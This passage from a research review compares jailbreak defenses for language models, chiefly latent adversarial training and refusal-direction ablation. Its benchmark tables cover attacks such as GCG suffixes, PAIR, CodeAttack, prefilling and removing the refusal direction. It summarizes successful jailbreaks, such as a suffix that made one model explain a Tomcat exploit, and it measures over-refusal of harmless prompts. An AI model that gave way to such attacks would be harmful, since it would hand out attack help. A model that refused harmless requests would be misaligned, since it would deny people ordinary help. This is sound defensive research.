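| Mixture of all 11 types | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The exact figures should be treated with caution. The test covered refusals over missing information and missing abilities as well as harmful requests, and such low numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse. But the mixture beat every single-type direction by a wide margin in Gemma and Llama, so the choice of prompts can matter a great deal. This result also shows that one direction can cover most kinds of refusal if the prompts used to derive it are varied enough.

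Refusals of harmful requests may be simpler than other refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that their activations vary more along a single main direction, while over-refusals need substantially more directions to capture 80% of the variation. A single direction is therefore a better summary of refusals of harmful requests, which ablation training is meant to protect, than of refusals in general. However, the variation in activations doesn't show how many of these directions cause refusal.

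### Prompts that still broke ReFAT

Yu and colleagues found in their own tests that GCG still broke the Llama model after ReFAT on about 13% of requests, and they print two of the successful prompts. The first is a request for code to get past a web application's input filters, with a suffix that contains the word "italiano". The model apologized in Italian for any offense and then wrote the code. The second is a request for a way to exploit a known flaw in Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server, with a suffix that mentions "Indonesian speech". The model addressed the user as "bro" and explained the attack in slang.

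It isn't entirely clear whether these examples test one attack or two. The caption describes them as GCG prompts that jailbroke the ReFAT model, but the column heading labels the answers as given under refusal feature ablation. If the researchers also removed the refusal direction while the model answered, the examples show the model failing against both attacks combined.

Yu and colleagues blame the narrow range of the harmless Alpaca instructions used to compute the refusal direction. But during training, ReFAT computes its direction from its own training data, whose harmless part comes mainly from UltraChat, so their explanation holds only if those conversations are similarly narrow. If they are, the large effect of the mixed direction suggests that more varied prompts would help.

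The suffixes may instead have disrupted the signals that the model had learned to use in place of the refusal direction. If those signals depend on ordinary English wording, a better estimate of the direction wouldn't protect them. A separate search for each prompt could disturb them during training, but targeted LAT that aims only at plain English answers would probably miss the same failures. Yu and colleagues' restoration test could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could compute a new refusal direction from Italian and slang prompts, restore its usual value while the suffix is in place, and see whether the model refuses again.

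## Benchmark tests run by the authors of direction-ablation methods

Yu et al. and Xie et al. each compared their own ablation method with latent adversarial training (LAT) on Llama 3 8B. In both studies, the two methods protected about equally well against most prompt-based attacks. The ablation-trained models did far better when the attacker removed the refusal direction, which is the attack they had trained on. Xie et al.'s method, DeepRefusal, also resisted CodeAttack, which succeeded against the LAT model about half the time. However, the models differed in other ways besides the type of perturbation used in training, so these results don't isolate its effect.

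### ReFAT against LAT

Yu and colleagues tested each model on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. They attacked with the HarmBench versions of GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates, but used an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, in place of GPT-4 to write PAIR's prompts. In a fifth attack, they removed the refusal direction while the model answered and restored the harmless mean. Three classifiers judged every answer, and the attack success rates (ASRs) below are averages of their results. To measure over-refusal, the researchers counted how many of 100 safe XSTest prompts each model answered.

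| Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | Embedding method | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, ASR | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR, ASR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| AutoDAN, ASR | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Human-written templates, ASR | 7.1% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Average of these four | 16.6% | 16.5% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Refusal direction removed, ASR | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
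| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

LAT did better against GCG by 4 points, and ReFAT did better against PAIR by 9. With 400 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points for GCG and 2.6 for PAIR, so the PAIR gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the GCG gap could be. Averaged over the four prompt attacks, ReFAT is ahead by just over 1 point, which is too little to rank the methods, especially with only one trained model for each.

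AutoDAN and the templates also add little information on this model. With no attack, Llama 3 answered 10.4% of HarmBench requests harmfully, more than under either of these attacks, although that figure leaves out the AdvBench half of the requests. The averages over GCG and PAIR alone are 14.9% for LAT and 12.4% for ReFAT.

LAT and ReFAT differ most when the attacker removes the refusal direction. LAT lowered this attack's success rate only from 53.3% to 45.0%, while ReFAT lowered it to 10.4%. Averaged over all five attacks, the success rate is 16.2% with LAT and 8.3% with ReFAT, and this one attack accounts for about 87% of that gap. Yu and colleagues call ReFAT the only effective defense against it. Their results support this, which is unsurprising because ReFAT was the only method that trained on this attack. Neither they nor Xie and colleagues tested an attack that uses optimized perturbations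 of the hidden layers, where LAT would have had the advantage.

The over-refusal scores don't distinguish the methods. The original model already answered 97.2% of the safe prompts, and scores of 98.0% and 97.6% differ by less than one prompt in 100. ReFAT was also trained on 150 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and tested on the other 100. XSTest's prompts follow a small number of patterns, such as harmless questions about "killing" a computer process, so the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts. The refusal-trained model and the embedding method were trained on the same 150 prompts. The LAT model did equally well without those prompts, using harmless training data from UltraChat.

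ReFAT reduced the model's general ability only slightly. MMLU accuracy fell from 65.9% to 65.2% and the MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 6.98. Refusal training on the same data lowered the MT-Bench score more, to 6.85, so removing the refusal direction during training doesn't seem to have caused any additional loss.

### Mistral and Gemma, where LAT is missing

For Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, the closest comparison is with the embedding method of Xhonneux and colleagues, which also optimizes a perturbation for each prompt but applies it to the model's input. Yu and colleagues ran this method's training themselves, using the same requests and harmless data as for ReFAT.

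| | Mistral, embedding method | Mistral, ReFAT | Gemma, embedding method | Gemma, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, ASR | 19.9% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 11.6% |
| PAIR, ASR | 45.7% | 21.8% | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| AutoDAN, ASR | 32.4% | 28.5% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| Human-written templates, ASR | 10.1% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Average of these four | 27.0% | 18.4% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Refusal direction removed, ASR | 67.2% | 21.1% | 64.4% | 18.8% |
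| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 83.6% | 88.4% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| MMLU accuracy | 57.6% | 58.2% | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| MMLU questions refused, of 5,700 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 6 |

ReFAT was more robust in seven of the eight prompt-attack comparisons and refused fewer harmless prompts. This comparison is better evidence for ablation than the one with LAT, because both methods were trained on the same requests. ReFAT's advantage is also larger here than over LAT. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded less than half as often against ReFAT.

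Tuning may explain part of this. Yu and colleagues searched for good ReFAT settings but ran the embedding method with its published defaults. They report that small changes to these defaults often made the results much worse, which they took as a sign that the defaults were already well tuned. It could equally mean that the method is sensitive and needs new settings for new data and models. They acknowledge that a more careful search might improve the results.

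The embedding method also cannot substitute for LAT. On Llama 3 their averages were almost the same, but LAT was more robust to GCG and less robust to PAIR. The study did not include a LAT-trained Mistral model, so ReFAT's large lead under PAIR on Mistral might be larger or smaller against one.

### DeepRefusal against LAT

Xie and colleagues drew 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, but used at most 100 for GCG. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they included prefilling and CodeAttack among their attacks. They did not test PAIR or AutoDAN. They measured general ability with MMLU, MT-Bench and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

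| Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | LAT | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, ASR | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Human-written templates, ASR | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG, ASR | 24.0% | 62.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Prefilling, ASR | 86.8% | 82.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| CodeAttack, ASR | 87.1% | 58.8% | 49.2% | 0.2% |
| Refusal direction removed, ASR | 92.5% | 83.5% | 91.0% | 0.2% |
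| Harmless prompts refused | – | 39.5% | 28.5% | 29.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.8% | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.4% | 70.5% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.89 | 6.27 | 6.52 | 5.94 |

LAT and DeepRefusal perform about equally well on the first four attacks. The 2.0% under GCG is one or two requests. Xie and colleagues repeated this attack with three random seeds and got averages of 2.0% for LAT and 3.0% for DeepRefusal, a difference too small to matter. They report a standard deviation of 4.0 for LAT, but three success rates that average 2.0% can't have a standard deviation above about 3.5, so the figure probably measures something else.

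LAT's result under prefilling is more impressive than DeepRefusal's. DeepRefusal trains on harmful openings, and without that training, prefilling succeeds 83.7% of the time. The published LAT recipe doesn't include harmful openings, yet prefilling never succeeded against the LAT model here.

Removing the refusal direction again gives the most lopsided result, 91.0% against 0.2% for DeepRefusal. The attack is stronger in this study than in the ReFAT study, breaking the original Llama 3 on 92.5% of requests instead of 53.3%. Xie and colleagues remove a single direction tested for its control over refusal, while Yu and colleagues use each layer's mean difference without testing it. ReFAT might do worse against the stronger version. The studies also use different judges and requests, so ReFAT's 10.4% and DeepRefusal's 0.2% don't show which is more robust.

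Xie and colleagues also sent DeepRefusal models harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, with 440 translated prompts per language. The original Llama 3 answered between 20% and 29% of them harmfully, and the DeepRefusal version answered less than 1% harmfully in every language. The DeepRefusal version of Mistral still answered between 3% and 6% harmfully. These results are encouraging because a GCG suffix broke ReFAT by switching it into Italian, but the translated prompts here had no optimized suffix. The test compared DeepRefusal only with the original models, so ordinary refusal training might have achieved much of the same improvement.

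### CodeAttack

CodeAttack is the only prompt attack in either study where LAT and an ablation method differ greatly. None of the described training data imitates its code-completion format. LAT reduced the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 49.2%, not much below the 58.8% for refusal training, while DeepRefusal reduced it to 0.2%. The ablation seems to be responsible, because the same training without ablation left the rate at 46.7%.

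This directly supports the argument for ablation. The published LAT recipe optimizes perturbations only toward ordinary chat answers, while removing the refusal direction doesn't depend on the form of the answer. If CodeAttack works mainly by keeping the refusal signal low, a model trained to refuse without this signal should resist the attack.

The result doesn't hold on every model, however.

| | CodeAttack, original | CodeAttack, refusal training | CodeAttack, DeepRefusal | Harmless refused, refusal training | Harmless refused, DeepRefusal |
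|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.1% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 89.6% | 73.9% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 51.0% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.5% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 8.5% |

On Llama 2, refusal training alone almost eliminated the problem. On Mistral, CodeAttack succeeded 73.5% of the time against DeepRefusal, compared with 15.4% against circuit breakers, a defense that suppresses the activations behind harmful answers. So ablation made a clear difference on the other two of the four models.

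One possible reason for the failure is that Mistral's original refusal mechanism is weak. The model answered 36.7% of harmful requests with no attack, and Xie and colleagues had to train it to refuse before they could compute a direction for one of their attacks. A direction taken from a model that refuses weakly may be a poor guide to how it will refuse after training. But the direction can't have been useless, because DeepRefusal did protect Mistral against GCG (8.0%) and prefilling (0.2%).

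The successful models may instead have learned to refuse anything in CodeAttack's unusual format. The DeepRefusal version of Mistral refused only 8.5% of harmless prompts, far fewer than the other three. General caution can't be the whole explanation, since refusal-trained Mistral refused 33.0% and still failed. Putting harmless requests into the CodeAttack format and counting the refusals would be a better test. Without it, 0.2% could mean either that the model recognizes the hidden request or that it merely rejects the format.

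### Over-refusal and general ability

Xie and colleagues measured over-refusal on 100 prompts from XSTest and 100 from OR-Bench. A language model classified each answer as direct help, indirect help, direct refusal or indirect refusal, and gibberish counted as a refusal. The LAT model refused 28.5% of the prompts and the DeepRefusal model refused 29.0%, a difference of one prompt.

As with ReFAT, the models scored equally after unequal preparation for the test. DeepRefusal's training data includes 500 other prompts from the same two benchmarks, whereas the LAT model trained on none if it followed the published recipe.

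The refusal rates are also much higher than XSTest alone would suggest. LAT's 28.5% corresponds to refusing 57 of 200 prompts. If this LAT model resembled the one Yu and colleagues tested, which refused about 2% of XSTest prompts, then roughly 55 of the 57 refusals came from the OR-Bench half. This is only a rough estimate because the judges and prompts differ, but a model could refuse almost no XSTest prompts and still refuse more than half of a harder set.

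Xie and colleagues conclude that DeepRefusal doesn't significantly increase over-refusal. They give no figure for the original Llama 3, so their conclusion is based on comparisons with other fine-tuned models. The over-refusal rate was 39.5% with refusal training, which is higher than with DeepRefusal, but only 20.0% with DeepRefusal's training without the ablation. The ablation may therefore have raised the rate by about 9 percentage points.

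LAT reduced general ability more than DeepRefusal did, lowering the GSM8K score by 15 points compared with 3. Sheshadri and colleagues reported small side effects from LAT, but their tests included no math problems of this kind. Their KL penalty covers only UltraChat conversations, so it may do little to protect step-by-step calculation.

On MT-Bench the order is reversed. LAT lowers the score by 0.37 and DeepRefusal lowers it by 0.95. Refusal training alone on DeepRefusal's data lowers it by 0.62, so about two-thirds of DeepRefusal's decline may come from the data or from fine-tuning itself. LAT's KL penalty also tends to preserve a capable model better than DeepRefusal's imitation of UltraChat answers, which could explain the MT-Bench gap even if the type of perturbation had no effect.

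The capabilities table in the DeepRefusal paper contains at least one probable copying error. The MMLU and GSM8K scores for circuit breakers on Llama 3 are identical to those on Mistral, to two decimal places. The paper also gives two success rates, 0.2% and 3.3%, for removing the refusal direction from what should be the same DeepRefusal model. Neither problem changes the comparison with LAT, but LAT's 15-point drop on GSM8K needs confirmation before anyone treats it as a general effect of the method.

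### Which LAT models the two groups tested

LAT and ReFAT may both have had an advantage on the half of the test requests that came from AdvBench. The released LAT model that Yu and colleagues tested was trained on requests modeled on AdvBench, and they chose ReFAT's settings using prompts from AdvBench itself, which is repetitive. Only ReFAT had settings chosen for this particular evaluation.

Xie and colleagues do not identify their LAT model in the paper or on their code page. They write that the refusal-trained models used DeepRefusal's training set, with and without harmful openings, but do not say this about LAT. They probably used a model released by Sheshadri and colleagues, because they tested LAT only on Llama 3, and the jailbreak-resistant models on Sheshadri and colleagues' download page are versions of Llama 3. Its MMLU score of 61.9% is also close to the 61.3% average that Sheshadri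 and colleagues reported for their own three runs. The download page offers several LAT versions, though, so the two studies may have tested different ones.

LAT's measured benefit varied considerably between studies. It reduced GCG's success by 95% in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, 92% in tests by Xie and colleagues and 66% in the ReFAT study by Yu and colleagues. It reduced PAIR's success by 63% in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests and 31% in the ReFAT study. Different requests, judges and attack settings could all contribute to the variation, and groups testing a rival method have less reason to look for the conditions in which LAT works best. Sheshadri and colleagues say they built their public demo model to beat baselines with one technique, not to be as robust as possible.

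The effect of the refusal-training baseline varied even more. It greatly reduced GCG's success in the LAT study, left it almost unchanged in the ReFAT study and more than doubled it in the DeepRefusal study. The LAT study's version also trains the model away from harmful answers, while the ReFAT version only trains it to refuse. Some of LAT's resistance to GCG in the later studies may therefore come from this extra loss term rather than from the perturbations.

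Both comparisons can help someone choose between the finished models by showing which better resists a given attack. They can't show whether the perturbation caused the difference, because the models' training also differed in its harmful requests, its use of harmful answers, its protection of harmless behavior and its tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues also released three Llama 3 models that had received refusal training without perturbations. Attacking one of these alongside the LAT model would have partly solved this problem by showing how much the perturbations contributed under the new attacks.

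Xie and colleagues released their DeepRefusal version of Llama 3 in April 2026, so other groups can now attack it and the LAT models with the same requests and score the responses with the same judge. To compare the perturbations themselves, they would still have to train models with both methods on the same data, with the same loss on harmless prompts and the same amount of tuning.

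## Benchmark tests in which both methods are baselines

Several research groups have used LAT and an ablation method as baselines for their own new methods. Two of them tested targeted LAT and ReFAT against the same prompt-based jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues found the two about equally robust on three models. Yi and colleagues found targeted LAT more robust on Llama 3 8B, mostly because of a single attack whose results vary widely between sets of requests. In both studies, models trained with ReFAT refused fewer harmless prompts than those trained with targeted LAT.

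Unlike the groups that developed ReFAT and DeepRefusal, these researchers had no stake in whether LAT or ReFAT performed better. But they wanted their own method to beat both, so they had little reason to tune either well. Poor tuning would preserve the ranking only if it hurt both methods equally, which is doubtful because other groups can download trained LAT models but have to write their own version of ReFAT.

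### ReFAT and targeted LAT in the LATPC study

Yi and colleagues used the two methods as baselines for LATPC, which subtracts only the stable coordinates of the refusal direction. Their attacks include GPTFuzzer, which uses a language model to rewrite human-written jailbreak templates and keeps the versions that work. They also ran the adaptive attack from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, which combines a template with a random search for a suffix. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench requests.

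| | Original | Refusal training | Targeted LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, ASR | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GCG, ASR | 20.8% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, ASR | 62.4% | 40.3% | 11.3% | 23.9% |
| Human-written templates, ASR | 5.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GPTFuzzer, ASR | 6.3% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive attack, ASR | 91.8% | 87.4% | 12.9% | 88.1% |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | 10.0% | 18.6% | 44.6% | 29.2% |
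| MMLU accuracy | 62.6% | 62.9% | 62.2% | 62.4% |

Most of these success rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 159 requests. At that sample size, the gap under PAIR is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Yu and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction under PAIR.

A successful PAIR attack can produce a mild response. In one example, the prompt describes a fictional pandemic and asks whether people might come to resent the inhabitants of the region where it began. The ReFAT model described people's anger, while the LATPC model refused on the grounds of hate speech. Many readers would consider the answer acceptable and the refusal excessive. A lower attack success rate under PAIR can therefore partly reflect a model's general caution.

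The gap is largest under the adaptive attack, and it depends on where the requests come from. In the table below, JailbreakBench is a set of 100 harmful requests. The last two columns average the other five success rates, including the rate for direct requests.

| Source of requests | Adaptive attack, LAT | Adaptive attack, ReFAT | Other five, LAT | Other five, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12.9% | 88.1% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
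| JailbreakBench | 30.0% | 77.0% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| AdvBench | 67.0% | 65.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% |

On AdvBench the gap disappears, and the averages over all six rates are 16.8% for LAT and 19.1% for ReFAT. Other defenses also did much worse on AdvBench. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers, held the adaptive attack to a 12.6% success rate on HarmBench and 11% on JailbreakBench. On AdvBench the attack succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the undefended model. The attack was probably stronger on AdvBench, perhaps because it used a different template or a longer search. If so, LAT withstood the weaker attack much better than ReFAT did, but neither withstood the stronger one.

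A general tendency to refuse doesn't explain targeted LAT's advantage under the weaker version. Untargeted LAT refused 37.2% of the harmless prompts, more than ReFAT did, yet the adaptive attack succeeded against it on 85.5% of HarmBench requests. Targeted LAT's advantage may come from its extra loss term against harmful answers, which untargeted LAT and ReFAT both lack.

Without the adaptive attack, LAT's average lead is between 1.3 and 3.1 points. However, LAT refused 58 of the 130 harmless prompts, while ReFAT refused 38. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, but the training data may account for some of it. The study's training set includes 128 prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied the harmless test prompts. If the researchers trained ReFAT on this set but used an already trained LAT model from Sheshadri and colleagues, only ReFAT was trained on such prompts.

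### Signs of a weak ReFAT baseline

Yi and colleagues also applied ReFAT, but not targeted LAT, to three other models. It hardly worked on Qwen2 7B, where PAIR's success rate fell from 84.2% to 81.1%, GCG's from 24.5% to 21.4% and the adaptive attack's from 88.7% to 85.5%. Refusal training without ablation did better against all six forms of request. On Mistral 7B, PAIR still succeeded 72.3% of the time against ReFAT, compared with 21.8% in Yu and colleagues' own test. ReFAT did better on Gemma 7B, where the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 24.5% to 3.8%.

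Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, suggest that the ReFAT models received different or lighter training.

| TriviaQA score | Original | Refusal training | LATPC | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.4 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 52.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.0 | 17.7 | 18.4 | 19.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.0 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.5 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 25.2 |

Refusal training and LATPC changed the score by similar amounts on every model. The researchers attribute the gains in general ability to the harmless instructions in the training data. ReFAT also trains on harmless instructions, yet its scores stayed within 0.7 points of the original models'. Its scores should have changed more if it had received the same data and as much training. The appendix lists layers, learning rates and LoRA settings for each model, but no separate settings for the baselines.

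LATPC's over-refusal rate on Llama 3 is 26.2% in the paper's main table, the lowest of the adversarial training methods, but 36.2% in a later table. The second figure is more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that the correction applied during use lowered the rate by 16.1 points, from 52.3%. In that case ReFAT, at 29.2%, refused the fewest harmless prompts, and did so without such a correction.

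The other discrepancy is in LATPC's result under the adaptive attack on HarmBench, which is 13.8% in the main table but 30.8% with the same judge in a comparison of judges. The rate is between 26% and 32% with the four other judges, so the higher figure is more likely to be correct. Neither discrepancy changes the results for LAT or ReFAT, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry in these tables.

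### Three models with the same LoRA settings

Chen and colleagues compared their target-free method, which trains against many optimized directions at once, with four baselines: targeted LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and distributional adversarial training (DAT). *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) introduced DAT, which uses a diffusion language model to generate many prompts for each harmful answer, then trains the model being defended on these prompts under embedding attacks.

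For each model, all methods used the same LoRA configuration. The seven attacks include GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and TAP, which resembles PAIR but explores several lines of revision at once. Another attack translates the requests into other languages, and CodeChameleon hides them in code. The harm scores below are StrongReject scores averaged over the seven attacks. They measure how harmful the answers are on a scale from 0 to 100, so they can't be compared directly with attack success rates.

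| | Harm, Qwen 2.5 7B | Harm, Llama 3 8B | Harm, Mistral 7B | OR-Bench refused, Qwen | OR-Bench refused, Llama | OR-Bench refused, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 16.7% | 29.9% | 3.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 18.1% | 32.3% | 3.9% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 15.4% | 27.4% | 3.3% |
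| Target-free | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

Targeted LAT and ReFAT are never more than 1.3 points apart. ReFAT did better against all seven attacks on Qwen and six on Mistral, while LAT did better against five on Llama. The table doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so gaps this small can't show which method is better.

LAT and ReFAT both did little against CodeChameleon, which scored 22 to 26 on the original models, 19 to 23 with LAT and 19 to 22 with ReFAT, but only 6 to 9 with the target-free method. DeepRefusal did no better than ReFAT, with a score of 19.1 on Llama 3 compared with 22.3 for the original model. In Xie and colleagues' study, DeepRefusal had almost completely stopped CodeAttack on the same model. Either that success doesn't extend to other ways of hiding a request in code, or the DeepRefusal baseline here was weaker than theirs.

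Models trained with LAT and ReFAT have nearly the same general ability. On Llama 3, LAT lowered the average of three tests by 2.0 points and ReFAT lowered it by 2.4. One of the three is GSM8K, where LAT lowered the score by 15 points in Xie and colleagues' study. A drop of that size would lower the average by 5 points unless the other two scores rose, so the 2.0-point drop does not support the idea that LAT generally damages mathematical ability.

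ReFAT has a lower over-refusal rate than targeted LAT on all three models, but the ratios between methods are oddly constant. ReFAT's rate is 77.7% of targeted LAT's on every model (16.72 against 21.51, 29.87 against 38.44, and 3.63 against 4.67), DeepRefusal's is always about 84%, and DAT's is always about 71%. Separate measurements on three models would almost never match this closely, and the harm scores have no similar pattern. Some of the rates may have been scaled from others instead of measured. Until another group repeats the test, these rates shouldn't count as three independent confirmations that ReFAT over-refuses less.

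The baselines may also not represent the original methods well. Chen and colleagues list detailed settings only for their own method. Its perturbation strength is 15 on Qwen and 1.5 on the other two models, so they evidently adjusted it for each model. They chose the method's other main settings after testing how they affected finished Qwen models. Their general formula represents ReFAT as adding one vector of fixed length at a single layer. If they trained ReFAT this way, their attack was considerably simpler than the original, which intervenes at most layers.

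### Why the choice of training prompts matters too

Hu and colleagues compared DAT with LAT on 100 JailbreakBench requests but included no ablation method. One of their attacks, Best-of-N, keeps scrambling and recapitalizing a request until an attempt succeeds. Another uses prompts written by a diffusion model, which is also how DAT gets its training prompts.

| Llama 3 8B | Original | Embedding method | LAT | DAT |
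|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, ASR | 39% | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| PAIR, ASR | 30% | 13% | 15% | 8% |
| Best-of-N, ASR | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion-written prompts, ASR | 98% | 88% | 94% | 32% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 88% | 94% | 36% |
| XSTest prompts answered | 66.0% | 46.4% | 44.4% | 46.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.7% | 61.9% | 63.9% |

LAT resisted the familiar attacks but almost always failed against the diffusion-written prompts. DAT had an advantage because it trains on prompts of the same kind, though for different requests. Against a model trained on such prompts without embedding attacks, the diffusion-written prompts succeeded 23% of the time and Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time. Varied prompts and optimized perturbations therefore protected the model against different attacks. ReFAT also trains on a fixed set of requests and may share LAT's weakness.

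Unusually, the researchers tuned their settings on one of the baselines, the embedding method, and then used the same settings for DAT, so DAT's lead over that method can't come from better tuning. They don't describe similar tuning for LAT.

LAT lowered the share of XSTest prompts that Llama 3 answered from 66.0% to 44.4%. The scoring was probably stricter than in Yu and colleagues' test, where both models answered nearly every safe prompt, but the drop is still another sign that LAT makes Llama 3 more likely to refuse harmless requests.

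### Does the pattern hold for DeepRefusal?

Coalson and Hong compared LAT and DeepRefusal on five models, using both as baselines for their own method, which removes several refusal directions together. They used the official trained models where these existed and otherwise ran the original code with its recommended settings. They optimized new GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts for each defended model. The success rates below are averages over these three attacks and three others. The last two columns give the share of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered.

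| | ASR, LAT | ASR, DeepRefusal | XSTest answered, LAT | XSTest answered, DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 1.9% | 10% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 1.8% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.3% | 2.5% | 76% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 7.4% | 74% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.6% | 2.7% | 86% | 72% |
| Average | 2.1% | 3.3% | 61% | 60% |

The two methods are again about equally robust on most models, and Gemma 2 9B accounts for most of the difference in the averages. But the ablation method has no general advantage in over-refusal, since DeepRefusal answered more harmless prompts on the two Llama models and fewer on the other three. With 50 prompts, the 10-point gap on Llama 3 could easily be due to chance, but the gaps on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 2B are too large for that. The lower over-refusal in the other studies may therefore be specific to ReFAT, or to Llama models.

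### ReFAT and LAT retrained on eight models

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison and introduce a defense that makes the refusal direction harder for an attacker to estimate. They trained eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, three times each with LAT and three times each with ReFAT, using the published default settings. Four of their five attacks edit the model's weights, and the fifth, prefilling, does not.

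On Qwen 2.5 7B, ReFAT made prefilling far more effective. The average harm score under prefilling, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.101 for the original model to 0.528 with ReFAT, but fell to 0.002 with LAT. On the same base model, Chen and colleagues found that ReFAT cut the harm score under GCG from 49.9 to 6.2 out of 100. The attacks differ, but the opposite results also suggest that the two groups' versions of ReFAT differ substantially.

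ReFAT again refused fewer harmless prompts (3.9%) than LAT (8.1%) or the original Qwen (5.1%). This is less impressive when the defense has hardly worked, since a model that is still easy to jailbreak is less likely to over-refuse. LAT had the opposite problem on Llama 3.2 1B, where its harm score was only 0.003 but it refused 86% of harmless prompts.

Brugere and colleagues combine resistance to attacks, answer quality, over-refusal and MMLU accuracy into a single score that weights all five attacks equally. Across the eight models, the score averaged 0.517 for LAT, 0.391 for ReFAT and 0.469 with no defense. ReFAT scored lower than no defense on five of the eight models, and LAT did on two.

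The benchmark study also measured how much tuning matters by training 100 versions of each of five defenses with different settings. The five included ReFAT but not LAT, which was left out because of problems with its training. Tuning improved most of the defenses, by up to 0.32, which is about two and a half times the gap between LAT and ReFAT at their default settings.

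## Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

The benchmark tables compare finished models that differ in their data, loss functions and tuning as well as their perturbations, so they can't isolate the effect of the perturbation. Component tests can, because they retrain one method with a single part changed. (Researchers usually call these tests ablation studies, a term unrelated to ablating a direction.) The most informative tests, on DeepRefusal, suggest that ablation alone gives little protection against GCG, and that DeepRefusal loses much of its protection when the direction is computed differently.

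### What ablation contributes by itself

DeepRefusal combines ablation with training on harmful openings. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with both, with each alone, and with neither.

| Attack success rate | Neither | Openings only | Ablation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 62.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| Prefilling | 82.7% | 3.0% | 83.7% | 0.4% |
| CodeAttack | 58.8% | 46.7% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
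| Refusal direction removed | 83.5% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The openings account for nearly all the protection against prefilling, and ablation accounts for most of the protection against CodeAttack and direction removal. GCG succeeds 62% of the time against the model with neither ingredient, 50% with either one alone, and 2% with both. The drop from 62% to 50% may be mostly noise, since repeating the attack with three random seeds gave standard deviations of 8 points for the model with neither ingredient and 4 for the one with openings only. The drop to 2% is far too large to be noise. GCG pushes the model toward an agreeable opening and also suppresses the refusal direction, so a model may need training in recovering from both at once.

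GCG succeeded 2.0% of the time against both LAT and DeepRefusal in this study, but this is weak evidence about ablation. The published LAT recipe reaches that rate without harmful openings, while ablation without them leaves it at 50%. LAT also uses a loss term to make harmful answers less likely, which DeepRefusal lacks, and nobody has retrained DeepRefusal with that term in place of the openings.

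LATPC also owes some of its results to a correction it applies while the model is in use, rather than to ablation. Yi and colleagues switched off this correction and repeated the adaptive attack.

| | Attack success without correction | With correction | Harmless refused without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.9% | 13.8% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.7% | 26.4% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
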